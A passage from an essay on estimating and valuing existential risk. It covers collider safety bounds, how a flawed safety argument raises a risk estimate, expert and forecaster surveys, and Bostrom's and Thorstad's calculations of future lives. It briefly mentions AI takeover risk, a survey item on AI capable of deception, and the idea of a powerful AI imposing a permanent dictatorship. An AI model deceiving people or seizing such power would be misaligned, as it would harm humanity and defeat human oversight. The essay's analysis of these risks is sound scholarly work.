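Kent objected to how physicists had described the RHIC figures. An upper bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years would be negligible as a risk to one person, but the accident would have killed all 6 billion people then alive, so the bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

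| Evidence | Feared event | Ceiling on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cosmic-ray collisions | Vacuum decay | 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> | Practically none |
| The Moon's survival, favourable assumptions | Strangelet | 2 in 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.12 |
| The rate of supernovae | Strangelet | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| The Moon's survival, cautious assumptions | Strangelet | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

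Some of the physicists' reassurances were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. But at their upper limit on the risk, RHIC would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet in that time, which implies about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven panel, in the first version of its report, described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the panel withdrew the remark, refined its calculations and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

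Kent suggested a much stricter limit. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of accidents that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. An accident that kills everyone would have the same expected death toll at a probability of roughly 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, before counting future generations.

Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population to test whether the bound was reassuring on its own, as the physicists had suggested, and for that purpose the multiplication is correct. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova calculation, called it "absurd". His objection would be fair against anyone who took the result, 120 deaths, as a forecast. It is the most deaths the evidence allows, and Kent himself says that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right.

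Others proposed that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, which Kent put at around one in a billion per year. He replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He was more sympathetic to the argument that RHIC's benefits should count, since a discovery in physics might save many lives. But that is an argument for accepting a risk, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

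### When the safety argument may be wrong

The panel preferred to rely on theory, which it thought ruled out a disaster. With stakes this high, it matters how far a theoretical argument can be trusted. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how a risk estimate can include the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with the argument sound or with it flawed. The probability of X and A together is P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Adding the two cases gives:

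P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster. This is only P(X|A), because their calculation assumes that their argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total is:

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The risk is a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. The same correction would hardly have changed an estimate of 10%, so the formula matters most for claims that something is almost impossible.

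Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The supernova argument has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into failures of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. Wilczek's early reasons for ruling out black holes at RHIC are another example, since they rested on assumptions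 that string theorists later undermined.

Attempts to repair a flawed argument can also go wrong. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the collider reviews had overlooked the fact that observers can only ever find that their own planet has survived. They reasoned that if disasters such as vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They estimated that natural disasters would destroy a given planet at most once per billion years. Assuming that colliders are at least 1,000 times less dangerous than nature, they put the collider risk below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date a planet formed is no evidence about hazards that can destroy it only after it has formed. This objection seems weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming. But Kent added that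 the Brookhaven panel's cautious assumptions supported a factor of only 10, not 1,000.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster when the argument is flawed must be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and said the safety report should not be treated as final.

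The formula is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on P(X|not A), the hardest term to estimate. If a safety argument fails, we return to what we would have believed without it. As Jaffe and colleagues pointed out about their own bounds, an error in a calculation about cosmic rays does not make strangelets any more likely to exist. Someone who would have put the danger at 1 in a billion before reading any safety report can therefore accept the formula without being alarmed. A 0.15% chance seems high for a disaster that requires several unlikely things to be true at once.

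Ord and colleagues' practical advice is easier to accept. A second argument helps a great deal if it does not share the first one's assumptions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The LHC review partly followed this approach, since its argument from dense stars still works if black holes do not evaporate. A laboratory can also pay a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case, as Kent suggested in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000).

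### Asking experts and forecasters

Most hazards that an existential risk centre studies have no equivalent of cosmic rays, so researchers often ask people for their judgement. Nearly half the sources that Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed relied at least partly on such judgement, including all those on AI.

Experts are sometimes reluctant to answer questions about unprecedented events. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they first disputed that it could happen. After he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them describe such a disease, most gave reasonably similar answers. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations.

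The best-known estimate of total existential risk is Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and all natural hazards together about 1 in 10,000. He presented these as rough judgements, intended to be right to within an order of magnitude. They usefully summarise what one well-informed person believes, but nobody can check them as they could check the supernova calculation.

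In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to improve on individual opinion. The participants were 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone, then spent months debating them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

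The superforecasters have a strong record, but Beard, Rowe and Fox report that their advantage shrinks considerably for events more than a year away. When the institute later scored the tournament's early questions, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and specialists about 9%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This result slightly favours the specialists on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

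A newer survey uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if organisations carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

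"Catastrophic" here has a much lower threshold than extinction. More than a million deaths would count, about one person in 8,000, as would financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The risks also overlap. If 18 risks with a 10% chance each were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, which the experts were not asked about and may not believe. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking AI risks than for estimating the chance of extinction.

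| Source | Whose judgement | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 specialists | Human extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 272 AI experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm within five years, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |

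None of these figures is tiny, and some researchers reject the label "low probability" for AI. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, told a Toronto audience at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *Sock puppets*. The flawed-argument formula hardly matters for someone who holds that view, and the dispute is about whether the high number is justified.

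### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes from the records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid because they understand how it moves. Neither kind of evidence exists for extinction by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Forecasters can earn trust by making many accurate predictions, but this hardly works for very rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that really have a 0.01% chance, it takes about 300 questions before the lack of disasters becomes strong evidence that the forecaster is exaggerating. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments need a justification people can examine before they restrict what people do, and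 that a number based on intuition doesn't provide one.

The usual reply is that nobody can avoid using a number, at least implicitly. Doing nothing is also a choice, as Price points out, and whether it is a good one depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and would cut the risk of a disaster by a tenth, and officials value avoiding that disaster at $1 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Officials who accept those figures but reject the programme are acting as if the probability is lower.

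This reply shows that the decision depends on a probability, but it does not make estimates of that probability more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the reply, because they recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and a cheap research programme could be one. Their objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions that are justified only if the high estimates are right. Anyone who proposes such restrictions should have evidence about how the disaster would happen, as well as a survey.

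### Using a range that spans orders of magnitude

When estimates differ this much, a funder can work out how high the probability would have to be to change its decision. In the emergency-room example, tests were worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%, and an operation above about 20%. If similar thresholds applied to AI, the tournament's figures of 0.4% and 3% would both justify investigation but not drastic action, so the funder would not need to know which group was right.

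If the threshold lies inside the range of estimates, the funder has to combine them. To calculate expected value, the funder should multiply each probability by how much they trust it and add the results, as in the flawed-argument formula. Suppose two equally trusted advisers put a risk at 1 in 10 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 20. Someone who picks the midpoint in orders of magnitude gets about 1 in 3,200, which gives far too little weight to the possibility that the first adviser is right.

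A single high estimate can also dominate an average, so it matters how much trust that estimate deserves. Suppose a programme is worth funding only if the chance of extinction from AI is above 1%. If the tournament's two groups get equal weight, the average is 1.7% and the programme qualifies, but if the superforecasters get 80% of the weight, the average falls to 0.9% and it does not. The average reaches 1% when the specialists get a little under a quarter of the weight. A funder who is unsure whether the specialists deserve that much could pay for a study of the specific point on which the two groups disagree, if the study costs much less than the programme.

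## Valuing what would be lost

After estimating the probability of a catastrophe, a funder still has to decide how bad it would be. In the dam example, the stakes were 1,000 lives. For human extinction, the stakes depend mostly on whether people who don't exist yet should count, and on how many of them would otherwise have lived.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

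Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. If only people alive today count, he is wrong, because out of 8 billion people the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one another 80 million. But the larger war would also prevent every later generation from existing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, quote his reason: the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If all of that possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

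Parfit's ranking depends on whether the 80 million survivors of the smaller war would rebuild, and whether their descendants would become roughly as numerous as humanity would have been without the war. If they never did, the smaller war would already have destroyed most of humanity's future.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom put numbers on this argument in his 2013 paper. He supposed that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that someone lowers the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 10<sup>−8</sup>. The expected gain is:

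10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

That is 100 million people. Bostrom considered his assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and minds that run on computers. A $10 million programme that achieved this reduction would save lives at ten cents each, compared with about $5,000 each for malaria nets.

The arithmetic is simple, so any dispute must be about the premises. Three of them are moral: future lives count as much as present ones, they will be good on the whole, and adding good lives makes the world better. Bostrom's argument also requires expected value to be a sound guide even when probabilities are tiny, which is a separate dispute. It also requires humanity to survive for a billion years after avoiding this one catastrophe.

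### Views that reject the moral premises

Many people think it matters a great deal to make people happy, but little or not at all to create additional happy people. Philosophers call such views person-affecting because, in the simplest version, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, someone who never exists loses nothing, so extinction is bad only because of what it does to the people it kills. Parfit's larger war is then only about 1% worse than the smaller one, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk saves 80 lives instead of 100 million.

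*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still be a vast harm, since it would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths when the paper appeared. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million people alive today in expectation. A person-affecting view therefore removes the astronomical numbers of future lives but leaves a case that depends on ordinary costs and benefits.

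Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for such views. A decision to use up the world's resources changes who meets whom, and so who exists in two centuries. If those people have lives worth living, the decision is worse for none of them, because they would not have existed otherwise. Yet most people still think it is wrong. The rival total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, awkwardly implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Philosophers have not found a theory that avoids every such problem, so it seems unwise to base a budget entirely on either view.

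Some critics also dispute the premise that future lives will be good. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Few people go that far, but even a milder doubt lowers the expected value of future lives. If there is a 60% chance that they will be good on average and a 40% chance that they will be equally bad, their expected value is a fifth of what it would be if we were sure they would be good.

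Others give future wellbeing less weight simply because it is in the future. At a discount of 1% a year, a billion years of steady population counts for about as much as the next century, and Bostrom's 100 million lives become about ten. Most philosophers find this hard to justify, since a person's pain doesn't seem to matter less because of when it happens.

### Thorstad on cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the moral premises for the sake of argument and disputes the rest of the calculation. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) first distinguishes period risk, the chance of extinction in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over many centuries. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>.

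A billion years is ten million centuries. Thorstad asks how low r would have to be for humanity to have even a 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of lasting that long:

(1 − r)<sup>10,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>, so r ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 1.8 in a million

(His paper prints 1.6.) Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, 1 in 6, is about 90,000 times as high. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's reduction only looks small, because achieving it would require lowering the risk in millions of future centuries, over which we have very little control.

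Ord replied in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agreed that lasting a billion years requires very low risk, but said that the action Bostrom is evaluating does not have to reduce the risk to that level. There only has to be some chance that the risk falls that far for other reasons. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risk this low does occur in nature. Ord suggested that a 1 in a million chance of such a fall in risk would be enough, and said his own best guess was much higher.

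Ord is right that the action need not make the distant future safe. But its value depends almost entirely on the chance of lasting safety, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. A 1 in a million chance is too low to support his figure. It would reduce the expected future from 10<sup>16</sup> lives to 10<sup>10</sup>, and the value of the tiny reduction in risk from 100 million lives to 100, close to the 80 lives it saves among people alive today. If the chance is 10%, the reduction in risk is worth 10 million lives.

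### Background risk and the biosecurity model

Thorstad's next complaint is that analysts who study one hazard forget the others. People who escape an engineered plague may still die in a nuclear war. His example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who calculate the cost of saving a year of life as:

C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the spending, N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes we should expect in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the fraction by which the spending reduces the risk. They set C at $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's health systems up to international standards for a century. They assume that this would prevent 20% of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks but reduce extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone who designed a disease to kill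 everyone would try to defeat medical defences. L is 10<sup>16</sup>, assuming 10 billion people alive for a million years.

The paper estimates N in three ways. Model 1 uses a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Model 2 starts from estimates of laboratory accidents and assumes that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end humanity, a figure the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. Model 3 uses the pattern in past wars and terrorist attacks, where events become rarer at a steady rate as their death tolls rise. It extends the pattern to attacks that kill 5 billion people and assumes that a tenth of those lead to extinction. This very long extrapolation gives between 5 and 14 chances in 100,000 per century.

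To add background risk, Thorstad lets b be the risk of biological extinction per century and r the total risk from all causes. A century of life for 10 billion people is 10<sup>12</sup> life-years. If the spending lowers b by 1% in every century, it adds:

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b ÷ [r × (r − 0.01b)] life-years

If it lowers b by 1% in this century only, it adds:

10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01b ÷ r life-years

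The results for Model 3 are:

| Total risk per century | When biological risk falls | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (original model) | This century | $18 to $50 |
| 1% | Every century | $18 to $50 |
| 20% | Every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 1% | This century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | This century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |

At a total risk of 20% per century, preventing an extinction now saves about 5 centuries of human life on average, instead of the 10,000 centuries in the original model. The cost per life-year is therefore 2,000 times as high.

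Thorstad reads the original model as assuming a reduction in risk in every century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their $250 billion buys one century of protection, so their figures should be compared with his one-century figures. His figures are at least 18 times his benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. But rich countries often spend up to $100,000 on a year of healthy life, and even the worst figure in the table just about meets that standard. The corrected model suggests that a donor should buy malaria nets before funding biosecurity, but it does not suggest that public spending on biosecurity is wasteful.

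Ord replied that a million years is a reasonable lifespan to assume for humanity, since it is typical for a mammal species. He added that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan. This is correct, but the result then depends mainly on one optimistic scenario. Ord thought it would be more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. Another commenter asked him why, and suggested that this was the main point of disagreement.

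### How many people there will be

Bostrom and others usually estimate the future population from how many people the Earth could support. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, describes a future in which 10 billion people live in each century for 500 million years, for a total of 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Thorstad objects that people may not choose to have that many children.

Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the rate is already below two in many countries. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated what would happen if the global rate settled at 1.66. A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, so each generation would be at least 17% smaller than the one before. If the next generation numbered 4 billion, all future generations together would come to about 24 billion people.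 Geruso and Spears get a total of 20 to 30 billion, even if no catastrophe happens.

Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline in birth rates, but Thorstad points out that rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. Technology might also make children easier to raise, but washing machines and disposable nappies have already done that without stopping the decline.

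These are good reasons to expect a smaller population for the next few centuries, but they are weak evidence about the next million years, over which culture and technology could change beyond recognition. Ord similarly argues that the Earth's capacity is a rough guide to future population, but probably a better one than today's trends extended for millions of years. The possibility of permanent population decline also has a limited effect on the expected number of lives, which is still about 10<sup>15</sup> if there is a 90% chance of decline and a 10% chance of Bostrom's future.

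The case for preventing extinction also depends on assumptions about space settlement. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people begin to settle the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction then beats spending on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone wants to leave for the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

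The value of Bostrom's one-millionth of a percentage point varies enormously with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Expected lives at stake | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years at one billion people | 10<sup>16</sup> | 100 million |
| A 1% chance of that future | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 million |
| 1.66 births per woman, no later catastrophes | 20 to 30 billion | 200 to 300 |
| Only people alive today count | 8 billion | 80 |
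| One billion people, 20% risk in every later century | 4 billion | 40 |

### Why high risk can weaken the case

*High risk, low reward*, a companion paper by Thorstad, shows that advocates can weaken their case by arguing, as they often do, that humanity is in great danger. Suppose each century of human life has value v and the risk of extinction in every century is r. If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance that they prevent an extinction is f × r. The future they save is worth v ÷ r on average, because humanity will not last as long if the risk is higher. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which does not depend on r.

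Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%: half a century of human life. A reduction of one percentage point is worth a tenth as much when the initial risk is 20% as when it is 2%. Thorstad says in a blog post on the paper that both sides may have been arguing for their opponents. Ord had made much the same observation in *The Precipice*.

If later centuries are better than this one, the future is worth more, but the increase is much larger when existential risk is low. Suppose a century's value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk per century is 20%, and almost 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%.

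The puzzle does not arise for anyone who counts only people alive today, because cutting a 20% risk by a tenth then saves ten times as many lives as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth. The values in Thorstad's simplest model are also large by ordinary standards. A tenth of a century of human life is ten years for each of 8 billion people. Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but he allows that it may still be quite valuable.

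### The time of perils

High risk today and an enormous future are compatible if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils, in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

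f × v × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>safe</sub>

V<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the future once the danger has passed, v × (1 − s) ÷ s. The first term is at most f × v. The second can be huge, because it is the product of the chance of preventing extinction now, the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and V<sub>safe</sub>.

With a current risk of 20%, a one-tenth reduction this century is worth the following number of centuries of human life:

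| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For work this century to secure a long future, the danger has to pass soon and the later risk has to be very low. If the dangerous period lasts 5,000 years, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, whatever we do this century.

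Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord lists virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that neither writer explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's people came to care equally about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect. This would strengthen its motive to reduce risk, but probably not enough for a reduction that large.

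The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument from economics. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so it makes sense for them to spend more on safety. In his model, under certain conditions, the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but notes that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And the model describes what society should spend, but the world will probably spend less because each country benefits from safety that others pay for.

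Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural hazards make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of the total existential risk. An engineered disease or a hostile AI could travel to Mars. Colonies many light years apart might have years of warning, but such colonies are millennia in the future.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth argument, that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. He says in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission matters because many of the people who consider the present risk high think AI is its largest source. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that AI is a transition risk, meaning that the world may have to survive the arrival of superhuman AI only once, whereas the risk of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons exist.

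This is a good reason not to assume that today's risk will continue forever, but it does not show that the future will be safe. On Ord's figures, removing the risk from AI would still leave a risk of about 7% per century, and at that rate humanity would last only a dozen or so centuries on average. AI would have to permanently prevent engineered pandemics and every other existential hazard as well. A system powerful enough to do that could also impose the kind of permanent dictatorship that Greaves treats as a possible existential catastrophe.

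### Uncertainty about the long-run risk

The published replies to Thorstad mostly accept his arithmetic but object that he uses one fixed level of risk when nobody knows what the level will be. The forum reply illustrates this with a British government review of climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true rate was at least ten times lower, and at 0.01% the chance is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4%. Over long periods, the lower rate accounts for nearly all the chance of survival.

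In the same reply, the writer puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a commenter asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, the writer called it a subjective judgement. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe will reach that point before another kills them. Together these assumptions divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> happy people.

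With Bostrom's more modest 10<sup>16</sup> lives, dividing by 100 still leaves his tiny cut in risk worth a million lives. So the replies answer any claim that high risk today makes the future worth little. To defeat them, Thorstad would need to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, and his criticisms of the arguments for it don't show that. But the replies also make the case depend on a guess about the chance of lasting safety, which nobody can check. If the guess is one in a billion instead of one in a hundred, only an immense future can compensate, and the argument then depends on tiny probabilities.

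If nearly all the value lies in futures where the risk becomes low and stays low, a funder should value a project that only gets humanity past one hazard much less than one that also helps to make safety last. Thorstad doubts that later generations would cooperate, since each would bear the full burden of its precautions and receive only a small part of the benefit. Ord agreed that people who work on existential risk often neglect this problem. One of his suggestions is a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to keep its risk within its share of a limited total.

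### Whether extinction is uniquely important

In all these calculations, extinction is the event to prevent. Parfit's comparison seems to justify that, as long as humanity recovers from any lesser catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden test the assumption of recovery with standard economic models of how many children people have.

Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about people alive today and spend on each risk until an extra dollar would do equal good on any of them. A donor who also cares about future people should then take the share of all present and future lives that each catastrophe would eliminate and divide it by the share of present lives it would eliminate. Alexandrie and Eden call the result the long-term value ratio. Extinction would eliminate 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population later recovers, so that only 2% of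 all lives are lost, its ratio is 0.2 and the donor should give priority to preventing extinction. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1 and neither has priority.

Recovery is certain in only one of Alexandrie and Eden's three models. In the model named after Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population, so survivors of a disaster have more land and income each and raise larger families until the population recovers. In a second model, social norms determine family size, and a population that has halved stays half as large as it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern birth rates, a shortage of workers also raises wages, so parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. With standard parameter values, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people reduce the long-run population by an even larger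 percentage. Alexandrie and Eden warn against relying on that exact result.

A more robust result is that the population does not recover from a disaster that destroys people and property in the same proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories and machines, each survivor has about as much to work with as before. Wages don't change, so neither do the economic reasons for having children, and the population stays half as large. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that even the Malthusian model predicts no recovery if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

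The two economists use an imagined programme to show that such long-lasting effects need not involve catastrophes. It combines malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of investment for each person saved, which keeps capital per person constant. If the population then stays permanently larger, and there are 10<sup>24</sup> future lives at stake, $100 adds about 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times as many as a published estimate for spending on biosecurity. The economists say nobody should take the figure literally, and it is a good reason to distrust any comparison that multiplies a small present effect by 10<sup>24</sup>.

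Their framework also assumes that governments already divide their money sensibly between risks. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, preventing extinction may still be the best use of additional money. The models also describe modern economies, while in the largest imagined futures people or machines multiply until they run out of energy or land. Under these Malthusian conditions, the population would usually recover from a smaller disaster, so a funder who expects such a future has a reason to put extinction first. A funder who expects today's social norms to determine birth rates indefinitely should regard a war that kills half of humanity as half as bad as extinction, and Parfit's 99% war as almost as bad as extinction.

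## Estimating how far research could shift the odds

Research lowers a risk only when somebody acts on the findings, and advocates of an institute usually say little about how much this would reduce the risk. Even Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose $250 billion would have paid for better health systems, assumed that the spending would cut extinction risk by 1%.

### How research can lower a risk

A technology is easiest to give up before anyone has built a factory or a career on it, so that is the best time to find its hazards. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider began shortly before it was due to start, when a worrying answer would have meant writing off an expensive machine. Starting earlier leaves less evidence to go on. Even so, the US National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a report on artificial cells, concludes that discussions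 about governing some technologies may need to begin before the technologies exist.

Researchers can also develop safeguards. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that people can push such objects off course. Safeguards are easier to agree on than restrictions, since nobody has to give up a technology to use them. But they tend to cost more than research and need continued funding.

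Other research works by changing norms and rules, such as what funders will pay for and what the law allows. This can be quick and cheap if the people involved care about their reputations. It does much less to stop a terrorist or a secret state programme.

Finally, research can show that a feared hazard is not real. This lowers people's estimate of the danger but not the danger itself, which was always zero. The finding can still be very useful, because people can then enjoy the technology and turn to other concerns. But it saves no expected lives unless it frees money or attention for a real hazard.

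### A simple model

For research on a real hazard, a rough estimate of the benefit is:

relative reduction in risk = (F × A × S) − B

F is the chance that the research produces a finding relevant to a decision, A is the chance that decision-makers act on it, and S is the share of the risk that their action removes. B is the expected harm from backfire, as a share of the original risk.

Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of producing a relevant finding, officials have a 10% chance of acting on it, and their action would remove 20% of the risk. Ignoring the possibility of backfire, the expected relative reduction in risk is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%. If the hazard has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, the programme lowers that chance by 0.006 percentage points, or 6 in 100,000.

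None of the three inputs looks extreme, but errors in them multiply, as in any chain of probabilities:

| Assumption | Finding | Action | Share of risk removed | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
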